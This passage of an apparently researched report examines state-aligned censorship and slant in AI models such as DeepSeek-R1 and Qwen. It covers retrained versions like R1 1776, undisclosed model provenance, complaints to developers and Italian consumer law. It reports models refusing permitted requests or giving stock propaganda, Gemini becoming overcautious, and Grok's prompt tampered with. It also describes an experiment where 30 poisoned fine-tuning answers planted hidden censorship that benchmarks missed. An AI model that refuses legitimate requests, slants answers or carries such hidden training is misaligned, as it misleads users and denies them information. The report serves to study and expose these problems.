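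Running DeepSeek-R1 outside its developer's service achieves less, because the censorship is also in the weights. Of the censored answers that researchers collected, 97.3% were stock replies praising China or its official position, and only 2.7% were open refusals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a paper on comparing the internal workings of different models, identifies internal features in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government.

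CEIAS tested four Chinese models through OpenRouter rather than the developers' apps, and official Chinese messaging on Taiwan still dominated 81% of the 160 answers. The share ranged from 50% for GLM-5 to 97.5% for Qwen 3.5. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) got a different result when it put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and a set of mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' answers, but those from the version on Amazon's cloud did not. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, the two versions were almost indistinguishable, so the gap was specific to China.

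If both versions used the same weights, something else must have caused the gap. Amazon or the other host may have added a system prompt or filter, or used different settings. The measure is also limited because it counts distance from Western models as deviation. Switching hosts may therefore help even if the user keeps R1, but the user would have to test the new host to find out. People who use a router such as OpenRouter can fix the host in their settings; otherwise, the next answer may come from a different one.

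### Perplexity's R1 1776

When the behaviour is in the weights, the next easiest option is a version that someone else has retrained. The best-known example is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek-R1 came out. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity had a commercial motive as well as a political one. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, the company complained that R1's handling of a question about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan made it less useful for finance.

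Perplexity first had human experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. It used the list to build a classifier that recognises questions on those topics in several languages. The company then selected past user questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence and that users had given permission to use. This produced about 40,000 prompts.

Each prompt then needed a factual answer with the reasoning written out, because R1 reasons before it replies. Perplexity described finding good answers as one of its biggest challenges and did not disclose its exact sources, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It fine-tuned R1 on these question-and-answer pairs, adjusting the weights until the model tended to produce similar answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* notes that Perplexity released the new weights under the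 MIT licence, so anyone can use them commercially.

To check the result, Perplexity wrote a multilingual test of more than 1,000 examples. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. *R1 1776*, the model card published with the weights, reports that the model engaged with the whole range of sensitive topics. Because retraining on one subject can damage performance on others, the company also ran standard tests of mathematics and reasoning, and found R1 1776 on par with the original.

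Other researchers have confirmed part of this. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 all 10,030 of their censored questions through Perplexity's API and found no refusals or stock answers.

They then checked the accuracy of R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions by comparing them with uncensored answers they had managed to obtain from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. With 600 comparisons, chance alone would rarely produce a split wider than 54 to 46.

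This suggests that the retraining made the model less reliable than R1 is when R1 does answer. It does not show that R1's propaganda was more accurate than R1 1776's answers, since the researchers had set the propaganda aside. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1's assessment, Qin was not a student leader, and he signed the manifesto but did not help write it. The errors made Qin look like a more prominent opponent of the government.

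GPT-4.1 also judged the original's answers closer to those of a third OpenAI model in about 70% of cases. Naseh and colleagues treat that model as relatively unbiased, but resembling an OpenAI model is weak evidence of neutrality. Their accuracy result is more informative, though it would be stronger with human experts as judges.

Rager and colleagues found a different problem when they tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at two levels of numerical precision. Companies often quantise models by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed and usually has little effect on quality. The model explained the Tiananmen protests at 16 bits but refused to at 8. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version would discuss.

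The problem also affected Perplexity's customers. One of the company's engineers confirmed to the researchers that it had evaluated the 16-bit model during development but served the 8-bit one through its programming interface. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no refusals through the same interface, so they probably ran their test after the fix. Anyone who downloads a retrained model should repeat the test on the exact file they intend to use, particularly if it is compressed.

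### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft retrained DeepSeek-R1 too, and its data summary, Microsoft (2025), gives April 2025 as the release date. The approach was similar but used more data:

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material on slanted or censored topics | About 40,000 prompts | About 350,000 examples |
| Added safety material | None mentioned | 110,000 examples |
| Source of the answers | Not disclosed | Generated with DeepSeek-R1 |
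| Developer's own censorship test | More than 1,000 examples, multilingual | About 3,300 prompts in 11 languages |

According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* entry in its cloud catalogue, the model with the slant also produced the reasoning and answers meant to correct it. This is a surprising choice, and Microsoft does not explain there how it kept the slant out.

Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the card published with the weights, reports that both models scored 99.3% on the censorship test. It calls this the share of samples "blocked", evidently by mistake, because the metric counts the questions that a model now answers. Microsoft also rated how well each answer addressed the question, from 0 to 4, and its own model scored higher, but neither measure tests whether the answers are true.

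The card reports worse results for R1 1776 than Perplexity's own tests did. Microsoft found that R1 1776 became significantly worse at a set of maths problems in Chinese, while MAI-DS-R1 did not. In a test of 320 harmful requests, such as those about chemical weapons or cybercrime, MAI-DS-R1 gave less harmful material than R1 1776 or the original. Broadly removing refusals tends to weaken a model's safety refusals too, which may be why Microsoft added the safety examples.

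Microsoft had a stake in the outcome of these comparisons, and there seems to be no outside test of MAI-DS-R1 as large as Naseh and colleagues'. The company warns that the model may keep biases from the original R1, particularly cultural and demographic ones.

### Whether these models are still available

Both sets of weights remain on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In November 2025, the page for R1 1776 showed 57,030 downloads over the previous month, while the page for MAI-DS-R1 has shown 284 monthly downloads.

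It is harder to find a company that will run them. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page states that no provider has served the model since 12 December 2025. OpenRouter's *R1 1776* (2025) page listed no provider or price in early November 2026. It listed newer Perplexity models but did not present any as a successor. A user who wants either model now will probably have to run it on their own hardware or rent a server. Both models date from early 2025, so they lack information about later events unless the user supplies it, and newer models are far more capable.

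Newer products still use this approach. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sells access to Sakana Namazu, a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 was one of the models that refused most requests about political activity in China in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Sakana adapted it to Japanese language and business, and tuned it to reduce unnecessary refusals on certain topics and to limit bias. Sakana AI reports that Namazu beats Kimi K2.6 on a test of whether political answers avoid favouring one country's values, while keeping Kimi's high performance in maths and coding.

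Those are the company's own results, and it tuned the model for Japanese customers. Users elsewhere would need to test the model in their own language on the topics they care about. But Namazu needs no special hardware, and users can connect software written for OpenAI's interface to it by changing the web address.

### Running or retraining a model yourself

Users who run the weights themselves do not depend on a host. The main obstacle is memory. The minimum memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter and about 336 GB at 4 bits.

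| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 or R1 1776 | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| QwQ-32B (32 billion) | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |

These figures cover only the weights, and the model needs more memory for the conversation. A common data-centre graphics processor has 80 GB of memory, so the full R1 would need at least nine of them at 8 bits and five at 4 bits. R1 uses only some of its parameters for each word, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to keep all of them available. A 4-bit copy of QwQ-32B can fit on a powerful desktop computer.

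Compression makes large models affordable to run at home, but it also brought back the refusals in the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. A smaller model at higher precision may be a better choice than a heavily compressed large one.

Retraining takes much more memory than running a model, because the computer also has to store how each parameter should change. A common rule of thumb for full retraining is 16 bytes per parameter. For a model the size of R1, that comes to about 10.7 terabytes, or at least 135 of the 80 GB processors. Naseh and colleagues describe post-training at this scale as beyond academic resources. Some methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, but the processors must still hold the model.

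A university group or a small company can retrain a small model. Naseh and colleagues retrained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on four processors. To test how easily censorship spreads, they added censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 ordinary examples. With only 30 censored answers added, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored some answers on other China-related topics.

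The experiment shows that whoever retrains a model can change its politics with very little material, and that ordinary tests may not reveal the change. The model scored 84.6% on a set of maths problems when trained without the censored answers and 81.2% when trained with 30 of them, and the censored model did slightly better on two other reasoning tests. The experiment does not show that 30 good answers would undo a developer's training. A user who downloads a retrained model from a stranger has no more reason to trust it than the original until they have tested it on political questions.

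For most people who retrain a model themselves, the main expense is likely to be getting good answers to train it on. Perplexity used experts, a classifier and a large supply of real questions, and still found it hard to get reliable answers. A newsroom or human rights group with its own archive might find this easier for a few subjects it knows well. It would need to test the model on questions left out of the training, because a model can pass a test on its training questions by memorising the answers.

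### Whose values replace the old ones

Every retrained model reflects someone's view of what a good answer is. Perplexity chose the 300 topics because the Chinese Communist Party censors them, and did not look for subjects that an American company might handle badly. It also has not named the sources of its factual answers. The retrained model may well be fuller and fairer on Tiananmen, but a user who objects to any state's influence would still want to test it on other countries' sensitive subjects.

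Bladon and Bent provide some reason to expect a new bias after switching models, since most of the models they tested moved towards their developers' home regions during post-training. They conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, not in the pretraining data. If so, more post-training may be able to correct it.

That conclusion is probably too broad. Waight and colleagues added Chinese state media to a model's pretraining, gave it ordinary post-training, and still got more pro-government answers. Also, one study measured a choice between countries, while the other measured the tone of free-form answers about China. Both pretraining and post-training can affect a model's answers, and a user usually can't tell how much each contributed to a particular answer.

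Reframing is likely to be harder to remove than refusal. A trainer can find refusals with simple software and see at once when they stop, but correcting a slanted answer requires someone to know which facts are missing and write a better answer. The tests reflect this difference. Microsoft measured whether its model answered and stayed on the subject, and Rager and colleagues looked mainly at refusals. Perplexity's judges did look for overly sanitised replies, but Naseh and colleagues still found accuracy problems that Perplexity's announcement had not mentioned. A low refusal rate is therefore only the first thing to check in a retrained model, and the list of expected facts described earlier is a better test.

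None of these repairs is possible with a closed model. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not release the models' weights, so a user cannot move them to an unapproved host or retrain them independently. Some developers sell a fine-tuning service, but only on their own terms and servers. If a closed model refuses to criticise the King of Thailand, the user can only switch models or complain.

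### Products that do not name their model

All of this assumes that users know which model is answering. Often they do not, because a company can download open weights, customise them and offer the result under its own brand. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. That made them the site's largest family of models.

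On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into this practice. Their report, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), examines Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen warn that a model can be renamed and passed into other products "without disclosing its origin", and that much of this use is hard to track.

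These uses are ordinary. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, Anysphere had reportedly built its own model on an open-weight one.

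The chairmen are mainly worried about security and economic dependence, and they want American companies to offer a competing open model. The uses they describe do not show that any customer received a politically slanted answer. A booking assistant rarely needs to discuss Xi Jinping, and Airbnb's customisation may have changed how Qwen responds. But a travel company's customers might well ask about food in Taiwan, and Qwen gave the official Chinese line when CEIAS asked about that.

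Customers have few ways to find out which model a product uses. Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so contracts and spending records may not identify the model. A privacy notice may not help either, because it usually lists the companies that receive personal data, and Alibaba need not receive any when Airbnb runs Alibaba's model on American servers. If the product's maker has published its model on Hugging Face, the page may name the original model. Otherwise the user can write to the company and ask for the name and version of the underlying model, who hosts it, and whether anyone has retrained it on political subjects. A business customer can address the same questions in its contract before it buys.

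Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen's twelve recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components inside an AI product. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These proposals are not law. A bill of materials would help ordinary users only if companies had to publish it or show it on request, not just give it to government buyers.

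Even a company that agrees to replace its model may need time to do so. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. In the meantime, a customer who objects to the model's answers can only stop using the feature or switch to a competitor, whose product may run on the same weights.

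## Pressing the developer and its distributors

Switching models doesn't change the contested answers that other users get, so a user who wants them corrected has to ask the developer. Developers have sometimes responded to public complaints within hours. But most of the best-known cases did not involve state-aligned behaviour, and in the two that came closest, a government objected that a chatbot had insulted or criticised its leader.

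### What to ask for

Most chatbots have a thumbs-down button, often with a box for comments. It takes seconds to use but rarely brings a reply, and the company may look at the rating only as part of a total. In a written complaint, users can ask the company for a correction, the reasons for the behaviour, the rule behind it, and disclosure of any government demand.

A request for a correction should describe the answer the user wants, so asking that the model write the flyer about Xi Jinping is better than asking that it treat Xi like Trump. If the user only complains that the model treats two countries differently, the developer can fix that by making the model refuse requests about both. The model would then behave like GPT-5.2, which refused requests about free and repressive countries almost equally often.

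A user who asks the company for reasons should ask whether the behaviour came from the model itself, a filter or a prompt, since the company can check its own filters and prompts. Pointing to another of the company's models that behaves differently can make the question harder to dismiss. For example, a user could ask Google why Gemini 3 Flash will write critical flyers that Gemini 3 Pro refuses to write.

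If a model refuses a request because of a company rule, the company should be able to say where it has published that rule, and the model's own explanation is not a substitute.

Finally, the user can ask whether any government requested the behaviour and, if so, whether the company can limit it to that country. Social media companies already do this through geo-blocking, which hides a post only where the law forbids it. The Oversight Board describes geo-blocking as a less restrictive way to comply with such laws. A similar limit on the model would not help a user in Thailand, but an Australian who wants a flyer about the Thai king could reasonably ask for one.

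### What the developers publish

Some companies publish rules that users can quote in a complaint. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies' models should behave. Google's AI Principles and Anthropic's original constitution refer to human rights. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and Osmonbekov notes that the company reported a score of 94% on its own test of this. A user who finds that Claude will criticise one leader but not another can cite Anthropic's statement about even-handedness, although the company's test may not have compared countries.

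System prompts are harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight developers. Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (the company behind the GLM models) did not. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs the changes, but it leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. These prompts do not apply to the programming interface.

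If a published prompt contains nothing about the contested subject, the cause is probably in the weights or a filter. This inference holds only if the published prompt is complete. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic replies from its chatbot Grok partly on a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison could not find that line in the prompts xAI had published, which the company was updating by hand. In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products.

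The European Union's code of practice for AI could produce fuller records. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write, for each model, a report that includes the system prompt and a list of topics the model should refuse. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, but users have no automatic right to see it.

Companies disclose even less about government demands. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish the number of government requests they receive for users' prompts and the models' replies, the number they comply with, and the number of accounts affected. These figures concern surveillance of users and do not show whether a government asked a company to change a model's answers. OpenAI also has a published policy that describes how it evaluates requests to remove or restrict content, including their effect on human rights, and says that it may tell the user about a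 request unless the law forbids it. A user can cite this policy and ask whether OpenAI has received a request about the contested subject.

DeepSeek gives a complainant much less to quote. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, compares the company's public documents with a list of disclosures and awards a point for each one it finds. DeepSeek earned no points for the first ten, which cover where its training data came from and who produced it. One of the ten is the instructions the company gives the people who create training data, which would be among the best evidence of any political rules.

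DeepSeek did earn points for describing how it filters its data. It says it removes hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement, and uses automatic and manual review to reduce the effect of bias on "the model's values". The description doesn't mention political content, although the Chinese standard DeepSeek helped draft calls for providers to screen for it. Asking the company directly may not help. Someone asked on its GitHub page for the name of its web crawler, a far less sensitive matter, and got no reply.

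DeepSeek's open weights partly make up for this, because outsiders can test them directly.

### How quickly a developer can act

The following five cases all drew wide press coverage. They are a poor guide to the average complaint, because complaints that companies ignore rarely leave a public record.

| Contested behaviour | Who complained | Time until a response | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
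| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Users on social media | Days | Google switched off images of people |
| Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi, February 2024 | A journalist, then an Indian minister | Two days | Google said it had worked to address the issue |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Users of X | Hours until the replies stopped; two days until an explanation | xAI published its system prompts |
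| Grok's replies about Turkey's president, July 2025 | Ankara's chief prosecutor | Unclear | A court blocked some posts |
| Gemma's false claims about a US senator, October 2025 | The senator | Hours | Google withdrew the model from one of its sites |

Historically inaccurate pictures of people went viral about three weeks after Google launched Gemini's image feature. Google disabled the feature on 22 February 2024, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised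 new product guidelines and a better launch process in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

No state had asked for those pictures, so the case shows only how fast Google can act. It may still help someone complaining about Gemini's refusals to criticise the Thai king, because Google has said publicly that it regards unintended refusals as a mistake. The user can ask Google to apply that standard to those refusals.

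On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began replying to unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white people there face organised extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one user who had only asked for a baseball player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours. In a statement dated 16 May in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

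xAI then published its prompts on GitHub and invited comments on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it promised stricter reviews of prompt changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Users got a correction and some disclosure, although the disclosure proved incomplete two months later.

Grok's South Africa replies did not follow a known law or official position. An earlier incident came closer to doing so. In February 2025, when Donald Trump was president and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was working for the administration, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed that change too and, as The Decoder (2025) notes, again blamed an unauthorised edit. Nobody has shown that the government asked for the change, but the incident shows that a complaint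 about political omissions can succeed quickly when a new line in the system prompt is the cause.

The case of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, shows what happens when the weights are already public. On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google CEO Sundar Pichai complaining that Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Within hours, Google announced that it was pulling the model from AI Studio, a website where developers can try Google's models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*).

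The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) quotes her second letter to Google, sent three weeks after the first. In her account, Google had replied that all language models make things up and that withdrawing the model from AI Studio had reduced the risk enough. She objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the withdrawal did not affect. She also pointed out that Gemini did not repeat the allegation when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent it.

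The complaint concerned defamation, but both of her arguments apply equally to state-aligned behaviour.

In all three cases the company could respond quickly without retraining the model, by switching off a feature, restoring a prompt or removing a model from a site. A user whose tests point to a filter or system prompt can reasonably expect a fast correction. If the behaviour comes from the weights, the user can ask for a date by which a new version will fix it.

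### When a government complains

In February 2024, a journalist in India asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the South China Morning Post. It was much more guarded when asked the same question about Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. The journalist posted the exchanges on X on 22 February and urged the government to take note.

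The next day Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, said on X that the answers broke India's rules for online platforms and its criminal code. Deccan Herald (2024) reports that he tagged Google and the ministry in the post, which suggested that further action might follow. By 24 February, Google had said that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics, but it did not say what the new answer would be.

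The journalist had a fair point about unequal treatment, and a user complaining about answers on Xi would need much the same method. But Google could have fixed the inequality either by answering more fully about Trump and Zelensky or by saying less about Modi. A minister who had just called the answer a crime was unlikely to welcome the first solution. This is jawboning, or informal government pressure on a private company to change what it publishes. If Gemini became more guarded about Modi as a result, the complaint produced state-aligned behaviour.

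Within weeks, the dispute over one screenshot led the government to issue a March advisory to companies across the AI industry. The Internet Governance Project (2024) describes it as requiring labels that warn of possible errors and a pop-up asking users to accept that answers may be wrong. The advisory also stressed penalties for unlawful content.

On 9 July 2025, a criminal court in Ankara, Turkey, blocked access to Grok posts that the authorities considered insulting to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to the republic's founder Atatürk, and to religious values. The court was the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, and it blocked about 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content* (2025) reports that the court acted after the chief prosecutor's office opened an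 investigation.

The order removed individual replies from view in Turkey, which is different from changing the model. It does not seem to have made Grok more deferential elsewhere. Eight months later, in March 2026, Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems criticising the Turkish authorities. The Board sent them from Australia through a cloud host, so the results do not show what a user in Turkey would have seen on X.

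A Turkish court went further in September 2025 and ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, citing national security and public order. The account was still accessible from Turkey when *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported the order. A block like this harms users in other countries less than a change to the model would, because they can still ask about Erdoğan. If the model were trained to avoid the subject, users everywhere would be affected.

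### Whether pressure has loosened a refusal

None of the five complaints made a model more willing to discuss something that a state wanted kept quiet. In the clearest success of that kind, a smaller case, Perplexity corrected the compressed version of R1 1776, which still refused to explain the Tiananmen protests. But Perplexity had built the model to remove Chinese censorship, so the researchers only had to show that it was not working as advertised.

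Developers that make no such promise have been much less responsive. The Oversight Board published its study on 16 July 2026, and four weeks later Osmonbekov reported that Meta had declined to comment while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not responded. Tang (2026) wrote in *Meta Oversight Board study*, an Associated Press report, that Anthropic and OpenAI had also not answered questions about the study by Waight and colleagues, which had come out two months earlier.

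Companies that said nothing to reporters may still have corrected the refusals in later models without announcing it, as they often do with other faults. Repeating the Board's requests on current models would show whether they did. A user should test the contested question on the current model before complaining. Meta, for instance, has since moved from Llama 4 Maverick to a new closed system called Muse Spark, so a complaint about Maverick may be out of date.

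Chinese developers show even less sign of responding to complaints. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear to have replied publicly to a complaint about censorship or to have changed an answer because of one. Refusals fell across successive Qwen models, but reframing increased at the same time, so the fall is not a counterexample. A foreign user could ask for a less restricted export version, which need not endanger the developer's registration in China, but none of the three companies is known to have offered one in response to a complaint.

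The companies that distribute Chinese models have more freedom. Microsoft, Perplexity and Sakana AI each changed their own copy of a model to get different answers. None of them had to persuade the Chinese developer, whose own product did not change.

No major app store or cloud host is known to have removed a model because of political censorship. App store action against DeepSeek has been over privacy. Large customers, who have more influence over suppliers than individual users do, may well have complained privately, but no results have become public.

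For a user who objects to a Chinese model, the company that built or hosts the product is a better target than the model's developer, because it can add a system prompt, use a retrained version or choose another model without Beijing's approval. The user might report, for example, that a travel assistant repeats China's claim to Taiwan when asked about food in Taipei, and ask the company to test a replacement on the same question. The user should still check the result, because a new system prompt may stop the model from mentioning the official line without making it supply the missing facts.

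Across these cases, users got results when many of them publicised the same embarrassing failure. Journalists helped to spread those complaints but got little from asking about state influence directly. Politicians had the most success acting alone. Blackburn got results within hours, and Chandrasekhar within two days of the original post. Their success does not always help users, because officials have often used this influence to protect themselves or their leaders. Missouri's attorney general, for example, sent AI companies demand letters over answers that were unfavourable to Trump.

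### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Oversight Board has the most developed proposals for changing this. It asks AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to the finished product. It also asks them to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law. OpenAI's policy on removal requests partly meets these recommendations, but a count of requests for user data does not meet the first.

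Another recommendation is that the company should tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and identify the country and restriction involved. If a model refused to make a flyer about the Thai king because of a Thai law, the user would then know the reason and could decide whether to complain or use another model.

A company can provide this notice reliably when a filter or written instruction causes the refusal, because it knows which rule it applied. This is much harder when the model learned to refuse from its training data. There may be no rule to cite, and a notice written by the model could be as misleading as the explanations the Board collected. The Board therefore also asks companies to look for such learned behavior at every stage of development, report what they find and correct it. This recommendation matters most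 for Western models because it does not depend on finding a government request. Developers could start by running the Board's country comparisons before each release and publishing the results.

The Board's remaining proposal concerns businesses that build on these models. It wants developers to explain their approach to such risks in standard documents, like the model card released with a model. In the commentary *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor also calls for continuous assessment by independent experts.

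The Board cannot make any company do this. Its binding decisions cover only which content may appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must respond to the Board's broader policy recommendations but need not adopt them, as Quartz (2026) explains. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek don't have to respond. A user can appeal to the Board over a post that Meta has removed, but not over a chatbot's refusal.

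The Board, which Meta funds, would like to work with other companies. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that none had publicly shown interest as of July 2026. Earlier that year, one unnamed source told Engadget that some AI companies had privately signalled they were open to it. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, citing Engadget, reports that Meta had so far declined to move the plan forward.

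The Board's recommendations can get results when a company cooperates. It asked Meta to tell users when their posts were removed because of a government request, and Meta acted on this in 2024. Meta says in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that notification rates rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Nearly everyone whose content it restricts under local law now gets a notice. Those users know which authority to challenge, but the notice does not restore their posts.

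## Complaining under consumer protection law

Unlike the Oversight Board, which a developer can ignore, a consumer protection authority can fine the company. The user also doesn't have to argue about politics, because the complaint is about the difference between what the company led people to expect and what its product does, whatever viewpoint the product expresses. Nobody could feel deceived if a chatbot openly sold as a guide to the Chinese government's positions called Taiwan part of China. But customers would have something to complain about if the company had advertised an impartial research assistant and a hidden rule produced the same answer.

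A user therefore needs evidence of both what the company promised and how the product behaves. The user can document the behaviour with repeated tests, such as making the same request about different countries. The promises appear in advertisements, app store descriptions and sign-up pages. Companies often rewrite these pages, so the user should save dated copies, along with the receipt for any subscription.

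### Italy's case against DeepSeek

A consumer law case in Italy led a Chinese developer to promise changes to its product, although the case concerned false answers and not censorship. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, handled the case.

On 11 March 2025, AGCM staff recorded what visitors to DeepSeek's website would see. The chat window had one warning, "AI-generated, for reference only", which stayed in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The home, registration and login pages had no warning about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. DeepSeek's terms of use said that answers "may contain errors or omissions", but the terms were only in English, and visitors had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link to read them.

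The authority opened its case on 2 April and wrote to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing. It got no confirmation that either letter had arrived, so on 16 June it served the notice by publishing it in its weekly bulletin (AGCM, *Bollettino n. 23*, 2025). DeepSeek was taking part in the case by late August, when it asked to see the file.

The AGCM relied on Articles 20, 21 and 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which put EU-wide rules into Italian law. Article 20 bans unfair commercial practices in general. Article 21 covers misleading statements, and Article 22 covers omitting information that people need to make an informed commercial decision.

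The AGCM held that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot is a commercial decision, even though DeepSeek's chatbot is free. It cited Italian court rulings, including one about the collection of used clothes, that protect consumers even when they pay nothing and sign no standard contract. It added that people who trust a false answer may then make bad decisions about their health, money or legal affairs.

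DeepSeek replied that no AI company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its existing warnings were enough. The AGCM never ruled on this defence, because the company offered binding commitments, which are promises that close a case without a finding of infringement. In its decision of 16 December 2025, AGCM (2025) accepted four:

- A permanent notice in Italian, below the box where users type and on the sign-up page, tells them always to check the answers because these may be inaccurate.
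- Answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance carry a further notice.
- DeepSeek translates its terms of use into Italian and shows that version by default to visitors with Italian internet addresses.
- The company works to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, adding specialised questions and answers in post-training, and giving the model access to current, authoritative sources.

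DeepSeek had 90 days, until mid-March 2026, to carry out these measures, and 120 days from receiving the decision to report on them. The commitments have no end date. If the company breaks them, the AGCM can reopen the case and impose a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. For repeated breaches, it can suspend the business for up to 30 days.

According to the AGCM, the Italian terms would be the first version of DeepSeek's site adapted to any country. The company has no office outside China and had not advertised in Italy beyond posts on its own social media accounts. No public complaint about censorship is known to have won a comparable concession from DeepSeek. Still, the concession is modest. It consists mostly of warnings, and DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations without setting a target that outsiders could check. It also mainly concerns the website, because DeepSeek had withdrawn its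 app from Italian app stores in early 2025, while the Italian data protection authority was acting against it.

The AGCM brought cases similar to the DeepSeek one against Mistral AI, a French developer, and Scaleup Yazilim, the Turkish company behind the chatbot Nova AI. PPC Land (2026) reports that the authority announced the end of all three cases on 30 April 2026, with no fines. Mistral had offered its first commitments in July 2025, seven weeks before DeepSeek did, while noting that it already advised users to verify answers and consult professionals. Because the authority held a Chinese, a French and a Turkish company to the same standard, it is harder for a developer to dismiss such a case as hostility to its home country.

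AGCom, Italy's communications regulator, argued that it should handle the DeepSeek case because the chatbot works like a search engine and therefore falls under the EU's law on online platforms. The AGCM replied that web search is optional in DeepSeek, and that people also use the chatbot to write poems or solve maths problems. It added that consumer law applies alongside the platform rules. Users can therefore complain to the consumer authority without first working out what kind of service a chatbot is.

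### Whether the reasoning would cover censorship

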